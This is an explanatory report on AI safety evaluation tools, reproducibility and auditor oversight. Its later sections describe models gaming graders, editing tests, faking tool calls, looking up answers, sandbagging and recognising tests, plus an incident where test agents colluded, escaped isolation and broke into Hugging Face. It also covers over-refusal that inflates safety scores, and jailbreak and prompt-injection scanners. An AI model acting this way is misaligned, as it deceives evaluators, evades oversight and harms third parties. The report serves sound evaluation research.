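# Open and Closed Safety Evaluation Tools for AI, and the Oversight of AI Auditors

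## The parts of a safety evaluation and the people who run it

An AI safety evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something dangerous or tends to behave in ways its developer does not want. One evaluation might measure how well a model breaks into computer systems, and another might measure how readily it deceives its user. Developers cite the results when they claim a model is safe enough to release.

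Such claims raise two questions. The first is which parts of an evaluation should be public. Publication lets other people check the work, but it also makes gaming easier, i.e., raising a test score without improving what the test is meant to measure. Some published tools also provide attacker uplift, the extra ability to do harm that someone gains from a tool. The second question is who should check the evaluators. Stan reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026) that six companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, have voluntarily promised to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. The two questions are related because the less of a test is public, the more a reader has to trust whoever ran it.

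### One test from start to finish

The UK AI Security Institute, the British government's body for testing advanced AI, gives away *Inspect*, a program for building and running evaluations. The program's guide includes a short example that shows all the parts of a test in use. The example is a capture-the-flag challenge, a format used in computer security contests. Somebody hides a short string of text, the flag, on a computer, and the player, in this case an AI model, has to search or break in to find it.

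The test begins with a file of challenges. Each entry pairs a task, given to the model as a prompt, with the flag the model has to find. The flags make up the answer key, which is the set of correct answers (or, in other tests, success conditions) used to score the model's work. The harness is the software that gives the model tasks and tools and records what it does. In this example, it then sends the prompt and opens a command line inside a sandbox, an isolated container meant to keep the model's commands away from other machines. The model reasons about what to try, issues a command, reads the output and tries again until it submits an answer. If the answer is wrong, it has two more attempts.

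A grader, in this case a few lines of code, checks whether the flag appears anywhere in the submitted answer. The harness stores a transcript, the full record of what the model wrote and did. It also reports a score, typically the share of challenges passed.

A longer version of the same example caps each run at 30 messages. Settings like this affect the result. A model that needs 45 messages to find a flag will fail under a cap of 30 but may well pass under a cap of 100, so a score is hard to interpret without the harness settings.

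Matching text works for flags because a flag is either right or wrong. Many safety questions have less clear-cut answers, so the grader may be a person or a second model. In a security advice example from Inspect's guide, one question is about how to store passwords, and the answer key is "strong hashing algorithms with salt like Argon2 or bcrypt". A model judges whether the response means the same thing, even if the wording differs. The model under test grades its own answers unless the user names a different grader, and the score alone does not show which model did the grading.

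Some tests have no ordinary answer key. Petri, a tool for finding troubling behaviour such as deception, starts from a "seed", a paragraph that describes a situation. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* explains that one model (the "auditor") uses the seed to invent a user and talks to the model under test for up to 30 turns. If the model resists, the auditor backs up and tries another approach. A "judge" model then reads the transcript and scores it from 1 to 10 on up to 38 dimensions, justifying each score in writing. The scoring rubric replaces the flags used in the hacking test. Petri's "auditor" is software, but in law and policy an AI auditor is a person or organisation outside the developer that tests a model or checks the developer's safety claims.

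### A test can be partly open

The tasks, answer key, harness, grader and resulting records together make up the evaluation tooling. A test's owner can publish or withhold each part separately, though people often describe a whole test as open or closed. For example, Inspect's hacking example is a one-page program that loads its challenges from a separate file, so its owner could publish the program and keep the challenges private.

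A held-out set is a group of test items that an evaluator keeps secret so that nobody can train a model on them. It protects against contamination, which is a model's exposure to items or answers before or during the test. Secrecy also has drawbacks, which differ between the parts of an evaluation.

| Part | In the capture-the-flag test | What outsiders cannot check if it stays secret |
|---|---|---|
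| Tasks | Prompts and the files that go with them | Whether the challenges resemble real break-ins |
| Answer key | The flags | Whether an answer marked wrong really was wrong |
| Harness | Command line, sandbox, limits on attempts and messages | Whether the model had a fair chance to show its ability |
| Grader | The rule that the flag must appear in the answer | Whether the rule passes bad answers or fails good ones |
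| Transcript | Every command and every reply | Whether the model found the flag by the intended route |

In September 2025 Arcadia Impact, which then ran a large public library of Inspect tests, collected feedback from eight staff at the British institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). These users did not fully trust the tests and spent time running their own quality checks. Some tests had crashed. Worse, others had failed silently because a tool was badly set up or because the model had satisfied the grader without doing the task. Arcadia Impact was asking for money to fix such faults, so it had reason to stress them. Still, the users could look for the faults because they had the code, whereas a reader who has only a score has to trust that someone else checked.

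### The main open tools and who maintains them

Inspect is the most general of the widely known tools. It handles anything from quiz questions to long tasks in which a model uses tools. It is open-source, so anyone may read, run and adapt the code. The UK AI Security Institute released it in May 2024 and now develops it with Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that specialises in AI evaluation. More than 200 ready-made tests are available for it.

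The best-known collection of those tests is the UK AI Security Institute's *Inspect Evals* (2026). Its package page still lists the institute as author, but a London nonprofit, Generality Labs, now maintains the collection. Generality Labs accepts code only from contributors it has approved. Anyone else can report a fault, or keep a test in their own repository and list it in a public register. Quality checks on those listings are "fairly minimal", according to Inspect Evals' *About the Register*. Because the code is open, anyone may read and run the tests, but a small group decides what goes into the standard version.

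Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, built Petri to automate work that researchers had been doing by hand, from setting up scenarios to reading transcripts. In May 2026 the company handed development to Meridian Labs, which now works on it with the British institute's red team, a group that attacks systems to find their weaknesses. Anthropic said the transfer would keep Petri independent of any AI lab, so that people would see its results as neutral. The code is now independent, but any particular result is less so when a developer runs Petri on its own model, because the developer still chooses the seeds, the judge and what to publish.

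Two other tools remain with large companies and focus on attacks. Microsoft's *PyRIT* runs automated scans and multi-turn attacks against AI systems, and also supports testing led by a person. Microsoft's AI Red Team maintains it with outside contributors. NVIDIA's *garak*, which the company backs and updates with a volunteer community, is a scanner that sends a model many prompts to see what makes it fail. NVIDIA's *garak, LLM vulnerability scanner* lists weaknesses that include data leakage, jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) and prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material the model reads.

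Model developers can also take ownership of testing tools. In March 2026 OpenAI announced that it would buy Promptfoo, the company behind another popular open testing tool, and said it would keep developing the open-source version. The code can stay public after such a sale, but a company that sells models gains control over which tests get attention and which faults get fixed.

### Who runs the tests

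Evaluators differ in how much of a model they can see and in who pays them.

The developer sees the most, but it also has the most to lose from a bad result. Anthropic has used Petri in its alignment assessment of every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. Transluce, a nonprofit that builds evaluation tools, complains that most analyses of AI systems take place behind closed doors, at the same labs that deploy them. Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI, founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) in January 2026 on the view that companies should not judge their own work, as Fortune reported in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026). AVERI mainly presses for external audits.

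A developer can hire an outside firm to evaluate its model. The contract then determines what the firm may examine and publish, and the firm has a conflict of interest because the developer it evaluates also pays it. A nonprofit evaluator may be able to rely on other funding. METR, a research nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do, received about $17 million through a philanthropic programme, according to its *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024). With such funding, a nonprofit doesn't need to charge developers fees, but it still needs a developer's consent to access an unreleased model.

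Governments also run tests. The UK AI Security Institute uses Petri as a major part of its testing for whether models are inclined to sabotage AI research. CAISI built its version of Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, on the public code in Inspect Evals. Evaluators that seem independent may therefore share a lot of software, and an error in the shared code could affect several evaluators' results at once.

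Finally, some researchers test models without an invitation from the developer. Open tools have made their work much cheaper, and anyone with Inspect or garak and a paid account can test a model that is already on sale. But Diakopoulos points out in *Auditing AI Behavior* (2026) that outsiders can take part in testing before release only if the developer invites them or a law requires it. They also usually have only black-box access, so they can send inputs and read outputs but can't examine the model itself. White-box access, which adds the model's internal parameters, source code and training procedures, would help an auditor find out whether someone could remove a model's safeguards by retraining it. Even black-box testing depends on what the developer will tolerate. Meridian Labs warns Petri's users that model providers may block accounts that send too many harmful requests.

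### Evaluation, audit and the words around them

Writers on AI policy use half a dozen terms for checking, often loosely. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* uses "third-party AI assessment" as an umbrella term because current proposals include independent audits, a government body that approves models before release, and even assessors who work inside AI companies. The distinctions still matter, and an invented case makes them easier to see.

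Suppose a developer states that its new model finds fewer than one flag in ten, and that its safeguards stop customers from using the model for break-ins. Running the capture-the-flag test and reporting the score is an evaluation. In an audit, an outside firm checks the developer's statement by reading the transcripts, repeating some of the runs and testing the safeguards. Diakopoulos takes from a 2026 book by the Marquand House Collective the definition of an audit as a rigorous and systematic evaluation of the "core claims, expectations, or standards" that apply to a system. Diakopoulos suggests that "evaluation" or "assurance" may be a better word when a product team checks its own work.

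Now a hospital wants to buy the model and asks for evidence that it can believe the developer. Such evidence is called assurance, and firms usually sell it as a service. The audit report might be enough, or the hospital might ask for certification, a statement by an outside body that the model meets a named standard. But the hospital may never have heard of the certifier, and so have no reason to trust it. Accreditation addresses this problem by having a higher body examine the certifier and formally find it competent and impartial. Registration is entry on an official list, which shows that the authorities know who the firm is but may require much less proof of skill than accreditation does.

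California has recently put both kinds of recognition into law. According to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), the governor signed two bills on 9 September 2026. Assembly Bill 1405, a registration law, requires a state agency to set up an AI Auditor Registry by 1 January 2029 and bars unregistered persons from conducting "covered" AI audits from that date. The bill summary at CalMatters, a news organisation that tracks California legislation, describes annual fees, a unique number for each auditor and a way for the public to report misconduct.

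Senate Bill 813 comes closer to accreditation. It creates independent verification organizations (IVOs). The California State Assembly's *SB 813*, an analysis of an earlier draft of the bill, defined IVOs as AI auditors that the state agency designates "as having demonstrated expertise". The Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, says IVOs must also use credible methods and remain independent of the companies they assess.

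Neither law covers everything in the hospital's case. Both define a covered audit as an assessment of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. Under that definition, a capture-the-flag run would probably not count by itself, since it measures what a model can do rather than whether the company follows the rules. The IVO scheme is also voluntary. From 2029, a firm must register before selling covered audits in California, but it will not have to seek designation as an expert.

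## What open tools let outsiders check

Anyone may rerun a public test to check a developer's score, although California's new laws govern who may sell an audit. Open code makes this possible, but whoever reruns the test also needs a record of how the developer ran it. Such records are far from routine. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a 2026 notice from NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI, describes consistent practices for reproducible evaluations as "only beginning to emerge".

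### What a second team needs

Suppose a developer reports that its model found 66% of the flags in a capture-the-flag test, and another team wants to repeat the result.

The team first needs the same challenges the developer used. If the developer ran only 40 of 100 to save money, a different 40 may be easier or harder, which alone would make the two scores differ.

Repeating an evaluation also requires the exact prompts, including the format of the questions. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) put the same questions to models in multiple-choice and open-ended form. Changing the format typically moved the score by about 5 to 20 percentage points. On a test of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), models scored 19.6 points better when the questions were open-ended. Some of this gap may come from the grading, because a program read off the multiple-choice answers while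 a second model judged the open-ended ones. Either way, a team that has the questions but guesses the format could reach a different verdict on the same model.

The harness version can matter as much. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites a case in which Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro, a set of programming tasks, with one harness and 55.4% with another. The second team can't just pick the best harness, because *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) found that the best harness for one model may not be the best for another. It adds that earlier comparisons had not checked whether switching harnesses changes a score more than rerunning the same harness does, so some reported gaps may be noise.

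The sandbox has to contain the same tools. Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, give the example of a task that requires the model to inspect a project's history with the program git, in a sandbox that has no git. Any model will struggle with that task, whatever its ability. Internet access can raise scores, since a connected model may look up the answers.

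The second team also needs to know the sampling settings and roughly how much the score varies between runs, because a model chooses its words partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. According to *The Instability of Safety* (2025), a test that tries each harmful request only once misclassifies 7.6% of them. Setting the temperature to zero reduces the variation but doesn't eliminate it. *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from NAAIMES, an international network of government AI bodies, notes that the way a provider's servers batch requests can still change the output.

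The number of attempts allowed has a large and predictable effect on a model's score. If a model has a 30% chance of finding a flag on each independent try, it will find the flag within three tries about 66% of the time (1 − 0.7³). A team that allows one try will get about 30% and may wrongly suspect a developer that allowed three of exaggerating.

The team also needs the same grader, including the same version and instructions if the grader is a model. Gringras worked out that four of five findings would have changed, and some would have reversed, if a program that looked for refusal keywords had judged the answers instead of a model.

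Evaluators need to state the rule they use to calculate scores, because the ranking of models can depend on it even when the recorded results are the same. In *What Does an Evaluation License?*, Qin and Tong (2026) rescored one set of recorded attacks from AgentDojo, a test of prompt injection. Under the published rule, attacks succeeded 20.8% of the time against Gemini 2.0 and 27.2% against GPT-4o-mini. Under another documented rule, the rates were 32.0% and 19.7%, reversing the order of the two models.

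Finally, the team needs the same model version, and a product name may not identify it. NAAIMES warns that two providers may serve the same model with different limits on input length, or in a compressed form that performs worse. A team that unknowingly tests a different version can't tell whether a mismatch with the developer's results comes from the difference in version or from a mistake by the developer.

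NAAIMES advises evaluators to record the model version, provider, exact version of the code, prompts and settings, and to keep full logs of both the model and the grader. Few published results include even the basic settings. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) gathered about 102,000 results from leaderboards, test logs and other contributions, and checked them for a handful of settings, such as temperature and maximum output length. At least one was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric. For 180 pairs of model and benchmark that both a developer and an outsider had reported, the developers' entries contained none of these settings, while the outsiders' entries contained 16.6% of them on average. Developers may have given some details in documents that the database doesn't cover, but readers would have to search for them.

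### Rebuilding tests for Inspect Evals

The maintainers of Inspect Evals have acted as the second team dozens of times. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (Abbas, Waggoner and Olive, 2025) describes their first eight months, by the end of which the collection held more than 70 tests. Much of the work involved taking tests from research papers and rebuilding them in Inspect, often with volunteers who worked in five-week groups.

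Papers often described their methods incompletely, and some of the original code had bugs. To check a rebuilt test, contributors ran leading models on part of it and compared the scores with the original results. They accepted deviations of up to 5% and investigated larger ones, which were "fairly common" because authors had not published details such as the temperature or which version of a company's service they had used.

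Money limited these checks. Contributors ran the whole test when they could, but often used a random sample that cost at most $100 or covered 10–20% of the items. Abbas and colleagues acknowledge that this adds noise and can miss rare but important cases. Tests of AI agents were also harder to check because they tend to have few tasks, and if a model fails all of them, the score doesn't show whether the test works. Contributors then had to read the logs for obvious faults, such as a broken tool.

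The maintainers adopted several controls:

- Volunteers wrote a plan covering the test's scope, scoring and verification, and a manager reviewed it before they started coding.
- Volunteers worked in pairs and checked each other's versions on part of the data.
- Automated tests covered custom tools, graders and data downloads.
- Reviewers read logs to confirm that a leading model or a person could complete the tasks.

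Some of these checks were manual, so people had to repeat them whenever the code changed. The project has since started using AI for much of this work. Inspect Evals' *Evaluation Checklist* requires a report on whether a new test's name, data and scoring match what it claims to measure, and an analysis of transcripts for each model. It recommends using AI agents to prepare both documents, and a human maintainer reviews the code before accepting the test.

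### Faults that outsiders found in open benchmarks

A test can be bad even if its scores can be reproduced. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) looked for this kind of problem by writing the Agentic Benchmark Checklist and applying it to ten popular open benchmarks for AI agents. The group included researchers from several universities, Transluce and the UK AI Security Institute.

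The checklist covers whether a model can complete a task only if it has the skill in question, and whether the grader passes a model only if it completed the task. Seven of the ten benchmarks had problems with the tasks, seven had problems with the grading, and all ten had gaps in how results were reported. Zhu and colleagues also ran experiments to measure the effects.

| Benchmark | Fault | Effect on scores |
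|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, airline customer service | 38% of tasks are deliberately impossible, and the grader passes an agent that changes nothing | An agent that does nothing scores 38% |
| SWE-Lancer, freelance programming | The model can overwrite the files that test its work | A model could score 100% without solving a task |
| KernelBench, code for graphics chips | The tests vary the numbers in the data but not its shape or memory layout | Overstates correct code by about 31 points |
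| OSWorld, web browser tasks | Websites changed after release and broke 13 of 46 tasks | Understates one leading agent by 28 points |

The do-nothing agent scored 38% on τ-bench, beating an agent built on GPT-4o, which scored 35%. On a leaderboard, it would have looked like a slightly better agent. Zhu and colleagues could find the fault because they had access to the tasks, some of which were impossible, and to the grader, which counted inaction as success. They also used the checklist to repair CVE-Bench, a hacking benchmark that had overstated performance by 33 points.

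OSWorld's error instead made scores too low. In a test for dangerous abilities, that is the worse mistake, because a low score makes a model look safe.

Other researchers have used the checklist. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) applies it to its own benchmark and identifies the lack of a comparison with human researchers as the main gap.

Expert review of this kind is slow, so Wang and colleagues used an AI agent instead. For each task, the agent read the instructions, the setup and the grader, then listed any faults and the files that showed them. It reviewed 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks and flagged major faults in 25.7% of the tasks. Safety and alignment benchmarks had the highest rate, at 42.2%. About half of the faults in those benchmarks were in the grading, which often relied on a model or a rubric.

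These figures are rough. People checked 56 of the major findings and judged 73% fully correct and 91% at least partly correct, so some flagged tasks are probably fine. But the agent flagged more major faults when it could also read transcripts of past runs, which the main survey did not use. The clearest support comes from Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line tasks. Its maintainers had independently proposed fixes, which Wang and colleagues broke down into 21 faults. The agent found 14 of them when it had the transcripts.

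### Working out whether a gap is real

Published details also let a reader judge how precise a score is. Suppose model A answers 170 of 200 questions correctly (85%) and model B answers 176 (88%). The 200 questions are a sample of those the evaluator could have asked, and a different sample would give somewhat different scores. The standard error measures the typical size of that variation. If p is the share of correct answers and n is the number of questions, then for model A:

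standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.85 × 0.15/200) ≈ 0.025

The standard error is about 2.5 percentage points for model A's score and about 2.3 for model B's. If the two scores are independent, the standard error of the gap between them is √(2.5² + 2.3²), or about 3.4 points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, from a lead of about 4 points for A to a lead of about 10 points for B. B's 3-point lead may therefore be noise. The test would need about 1,000 questions to distinguish a gap of that size from noise.

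A reader can do this calculation only if the evaluator publishes the number of questions and the scoring rule. The formula assumes each question counts once, as right or wrong. If the evaluator asks each of the 200 questions five times and treats the results as 1,000 separate questions, the standard error appears to fall to 1.1 points, though the test still has only 200. *evalci* (2026) notes that the correct standard error can be more than three times the naive one when a test repeats its questions.

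Results for each question allow a more precise comparison than total scores do. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), by Evan Miller of Anthropic, recommends comparing two models question by question, which removes the variation that comes from some questions being harder than others. Suppose model A gets 170 questions right and model B gets 176. If they differ on only six questions, all of which B got right, the standard error of the gap is 1.2 points and B's lead is probably real. If they differ on 16 questions, with B right on 11 and A on five, the standard error is 2.0 points and the lead may be noise. An evaluator could publish which numbered questions each model got right and still keep the questions private.

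The same arithmetic shows a weakness in the 5% check that Abbas and colleagues describe. If the true score on a large test is 85%, a score from 100 random questions has a standard error of 3.6 points. If the 5% means percentage points, a perfect rebuild would fail the check about one time in six, and a rebuild with a fault that shifts the score by 3 or 4 points could easily pass.

### When open code is not enough

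Even with open code, outsiders can't repeat a test on a model that its developer has withdrawn unless someone kept a copy. They can only test a later version, which doesn't verify the original result. *SoK* (2025), which describes an open tool for testing attacks on models, therefore treats scores from models on a company's servers as measurements from a particular date. It guarantees exact repetition only for models that researchers run themselves, on the same hardware and software.

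With saved records, a second team can regrade old answers without the model, but these records are often missing. Qin and Tong tried to reconstruct past results for 124 tests in Inspect Evals and had enough evidence for only 14. For many of the others, they had the code for the task and the grader but not the original answers or the grader's decisions.

A tool can also be published without anyone having checked it. In *Benchmark of Benchmarks*, Chu, Shen and colleagues (2026) tried to run 31 safety benchmarks from the two years after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Only 39% worked without modification. Some didn't specify which version of OpenAI's software library they used, so an update to the library could stop the code from running. Users then have to fix the code themselves, and different fixes may give different scores. Researchers cited benchmarks more often when the authors were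 prominent or the code ran as supplied, but Chu and colleagues found no such link with code quality.

It is also rare for two organisations to report scores for the same model on the same benchmark. Reuel and colleagues found that 98.2% of the model-benchmark pairs in their database had results from only one party. Of the 181 sets of results they could compare across organisations, 51.9% differed by more than their 5% threshold. Different settings might explain many of these differences, but that is hard to check when the settings aren't reported.

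## How published tests are gamed

A score can pass every check described so far and still mislead. The developer may have trained the model on the test, or tried many versions and reported only the best result. The model may also game the test while taking it, for example by tricking the grader. Neither has to involve bad intent. Test items can end up in training data by accident, and evaluators who say a model cheated don't necessarily mean that it intended to deceive anyone. Rules can restrain a developer, but stopping a model from gaming a test takes a better-built test or a better-trained model.

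### Training on the test

Much of a model's training text comes from the web, so it can include questions from a public test without anyone intending it. The model may then repeat a memorised answer. Researchers can estimate the effect by writing new questions of the same kind and difficulty and measuring how far the score falls. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang et al., 2024) did this for a popular set of school maths problems. Some models' accuracy fell by up to 8% on the new problems, while the leading models of the time showed little sign of memorisation.

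Many safety tests instead measure whether a model refuses harmful requests. The right response to nearly every item is a refusal, so the answers are easy to guess, but a leak reveals the wording of the requests. A developer could then train a model to refuse those exact requests while it still answers rephrased versions.

*Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart and Botter, 2026) examined four datasets in HELM Safety, a suite of safety benchmarks, that might measure this kind of refusal. Three were saturated, meaning that models now score too close to the top for the dataset to separate them. The high scores might reflect real progress, training on the published prompts, or both, but they can't show which. The suite's overall average also hides the saturation.

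A developer can also train on new items that closely resemble those in the test, which a search of the training data for copied text would not find. Singh and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, studied Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. When they trained a model on more of the site's data, its win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from similar prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Some of that gain may be real, because a model can also learn from the data what people like.

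An experiment at Anthropic separates the two effects better. In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov and colleagues trained older Claude models on cases like those in a test of fictional dilemmas. The models did better on that test but not on separate audits. Training a model on the rather different task of advising people on ethical dilemmas cut its own misbehaviour on the test to about zero. Both kinds of training would have looked like progress to someone who saw only the test score.

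### Reporting the best of many

A developer can also inflate a score by testing several variants of a model and reporting the best result, without training on anything related to the test. Suppose it builds 10 equally good variants, and each variant's score has a random error with a standard deviation of 2 points. Each variant has about a 16% chance of scoring at least 2 points too high. The chance that at least one of the 10 does so is 1 − 0.84¹⁰, or about 82%.

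If the errors are independent and follow a normal distribution, the highest of 10 is on average 1.54 standard deviations above zero. A developer that publishes only the best score should therefore expect to overstate the model's ability:

expected overstatement = 1.54 × 2 ≈ 3 points

With 27 variants, the bias would be about 4 points. The published score would come from a genuine run, and regrading the saved answers would confirm it. Only a new run on new questions would tend to bring the score back down. The bias is smaller when all the variants answer the same questions, because an easy set of questions raises every variant's score.

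Singh and colleagues found that Meta tested 27 private variants on Chatbot Arena in the run-up to its Llama 4 release. The site let some companies test privately and withhold the scores they didn't like. Meta's variants presumably differed in quality, so picking the one with the highest score may have selected a better model as well as a luckier score. But readers of the leaderboard couldn't allow for the luck, because they didn't know how many variants Meta had tested.

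### Refusing too much

If a safety test rewards refusals, a developer can raise the score by making the model refuse more requests of every kind. The best evidence comes from *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026), two of whose four authors work at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). The paper analyses answers from 192 models on eight safety benchmarks, using a method that psychologists developed for human exams.

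The method treats each model as a test-taker with an underlying ability, θ. Each item has a difficulty, b, and a discrimination, a, which measures how sharply the item separates stronger from weaker test-takers. The chance of passing an item is:

P(pass) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

A model whose ability equals an item's difficulty has a 50% chance of passing it. "Ability" here means whatever raises the benchmark score, which may be just a tendency to refuse.

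Fonseca Rivera and colleagues estimated each model's ability on each benchmark and looked at how those abilities varied together. A single "safety" factor explained only 47% of the variation between models. Three factors, which they named refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm, explained 77%. Models that did well on HarmBench, which tests refusal of harmful requests, tended to do well on the similar SORRY-Bench (a correlation of 0.89). But models that did well on either tended to do badly on OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards answering harmless requests that sound harmful (correlations of −0.67 to −0.77).

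Five of the eight benchmarks test refusal of harmful requests, and only OR-Bench-Hard was included specifically to catch needless refusals. A model that refused every request would score 100% on those five and 0% on OR-Bench-Hard, averaging 83% across the six. It would rank above a more useful model that scored 80% on all six.

The correlations show that a developer can raise an average score this way, though they don't show that any developer has done so on purpose. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the abilities separately, as some developers already do. OpenAI says that its GPT-6 Astra model improved on GPT-5.6 Sol both in handling unsafe requests and in avoiding unnecessary refusals. Refusing more requests would not by itself produce both improvements.

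### Exploiting the grader

The remaining routes depend on what the model does during the test. In late 2025 Hamin and Edelman of CAISI described a search of the centre's past transcripts. An AI tool flagged possible cheating, and people then checked every successful case that CAISI reported. The search found two kinds of cheating. In grader gaming, a model satisfies the automatic grader without doing the intended task. In "solution contamination", it obtains information that reveals the solution.

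| Benchmark | What models did | Kind of cheating | Share of logs, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench (hacking) | Searched the internet for flags and walkthroughs | Solution contamination | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | Read later versions of the code | Solution contamination | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Disabled checks so that the code would pass | Grader gaming | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench, CAISI's internal version (hacking) | Crashed the target without using the intended flaw | Grader gaming | 4.8% |

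The highest rate came from a partly secret benchmark, CAISI's version of CVE-Bench, which combines some of the public tasks with private ones. In one task, GPT-4o had to use a particular software flaw to make a server hang. It overloaded the server with data instead, and the grader counted this as a success because it checked only whether the server had stopped responding. Several models found the same loopholes in particular tasks. Such loopholes can work the first time a model attempts a task, even if the task hasn't leaked.

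Failed attempts were much more common than successful ones. Every model that CAISI examined on Cybench tried at least once to guess a flag, and none succeeded. On SWE-bench Verified, some models edited the tests used to grade their work, but the scoring system restores the original tests before grading. The rates in the table are therefore low partly because the scoring systems were robust to such attempts.

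Cheating can also make a result almost impossible to interpret. METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's "time horizon", the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. The usual test has over 100 coding tasks, according to Transformer, a news site that covers AI. METR detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same harness. In one case, the model hid code in its trial submissions to reveal a secret set of tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

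The result depended on how METR treated these runs. Counting them as failures gave a time horizon of about 11 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. Discarding them gave 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours, because little data remained for the longest tasks. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. METR did not consider any of the three measurements robust.

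### Looking up the answers

Cybench reuses challenges from past hacking contests, and contestants often post their solutions online. CAISI found three instances in which GPT-5 solved a challenge by looking up the solution, and one in which OpenAI's older o3 did. SWE-bench Verified has a similar weakness, because its tasks are to fix old bugs in real software, and later versions of that software contain the fixes. A model can cheat in this way even if the benchmark came out after the model's training ended.

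The effect can be larger on other tests. CAISI's *Background* reports that Scale AI, a company that also tests models, caught models searching for benchmark answers. Their performance fell by about 15% when Scale AI blocked Hugging Face, a site that hosts many benchmarks. But blocking the internet does not always help. CAISI discovered that models had found a Cybench flag in a configuration file that someone had accidentally left accessible.

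CAISI now runs its coding tests offline. For hacking tests, it allows software installation and access to a list of approved sites, according to CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*. These limits may make a model look less dangerous than it is, because real attackers can use the whole internet.

AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* counts attempts to cheat instead of successes. Every model tested on AISI's hacking tasks tried to cheat in some runs without being prompted to. Common methods included searching for solutions online, attacking systems outside the task and probing the evaluation software. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports rates from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% (67 of 475) for GPT-5.4. AISI reviews transcripts by hand before it publishes capability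 results and believes that no undetected cheating has inflated those results.

It is unclear whether more capable models cheat more. AISI saw no clear trend, but its comparison covered only five models from two companies, and it suggests that differences in training matter as well as ability. CAISI cites an experiment by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic, who made benchmark tasks impossible to solve honestly and found that more capable models generally cheated more.

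### The break-in at Hugging Face

The most serious known case began with ExploitGym, a public benchmark in which a model must turn a known software vulnerability into a working attack. In July 2026 OpenAI ran ExploitGym on GPT-5.6 Sol and on a more capable research model that it did not intend to release. It had switched off the safeguards that normally block hacking in order to measure the models' full ability. OpenAI meant the agents (the separate running copies of the models) to be isolated from one another and from the internet.

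Some tasks were impossible by mistake, because the vulnerability did not allow an attack. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, later investigated what the agents did. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how agents, many of them stuck on impossible tasks, looked for ways to cheat and found a way to leave messages for one another. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Some agents got out onto the internet, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face.

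Between 11 and 13 July the agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's live systems. They obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on 19 July, and told Hugging Face the next day and the public on 21 July.

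OpenAI first said the models had been after the test solutions, in a statement quoted in *OpenAI's accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* (Willison, 2026). The investigators found that information about the grader was usually a stronger motive. They used AI to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined at the peak of the attack. About 60% mainly wanted to understand the grader or get its code, while about 30% mainly wanted solutions or other agents' transcripts. The two motives often overlapped, and the investigators did not have time to check the classifications in detail.

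Within hours of setting up their message board, the agents had worked out how ExploitGym generates its flags and could produce the right one for any task, so they hardly needed the answers. But the published ExploitGym paper had led them to expect that the grader would also read their transcripts and reject flags obtained by the wrong method. METR believes OpenAI had not set up that check, so the flags would have passed.

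The incident shows that secrecy may offer little protection when the model under test can attack the systems that hold the secret. Agents could compute the answer key without seeing it, and the hidden details of the grader gave them a reason to break into another company. An evaluator that relies on secrecy therefore has to protect every copy of the secret material, including copies that other organisations hold.

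The agents also faked tool calls (commands or their results) in at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts. The fakes that the investigators noticed were small tests, and they seemed meant to fool the grader, not people. Still, evaluators rely on transcripts to catch cheating, so they need a record that the model can't alter. Willison (2026) reported that agents in another test also acted outside its bounds later that month. AISI had deliberately given them internet access, and they took unsanctioned action online in 19 instances across 122 attempts.

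### Recognising the test

A model may also detect that it is being tested and behave differently than it would in ordinary use. In a safety test, it might behave well only while it detects signs of being checked. In a test of dangerous abilities, it might sandbag, which means deliberately performing below its real level.

Developers now report signs of such awareness. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on "verbalized metagaming", meaning written reasoning about how the model will be graded or rewarded. The news site Forkast reports that Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found awareness of being evaluated in 41.1% of GPT-6 Astra samples when the model used a lot of reasoning.

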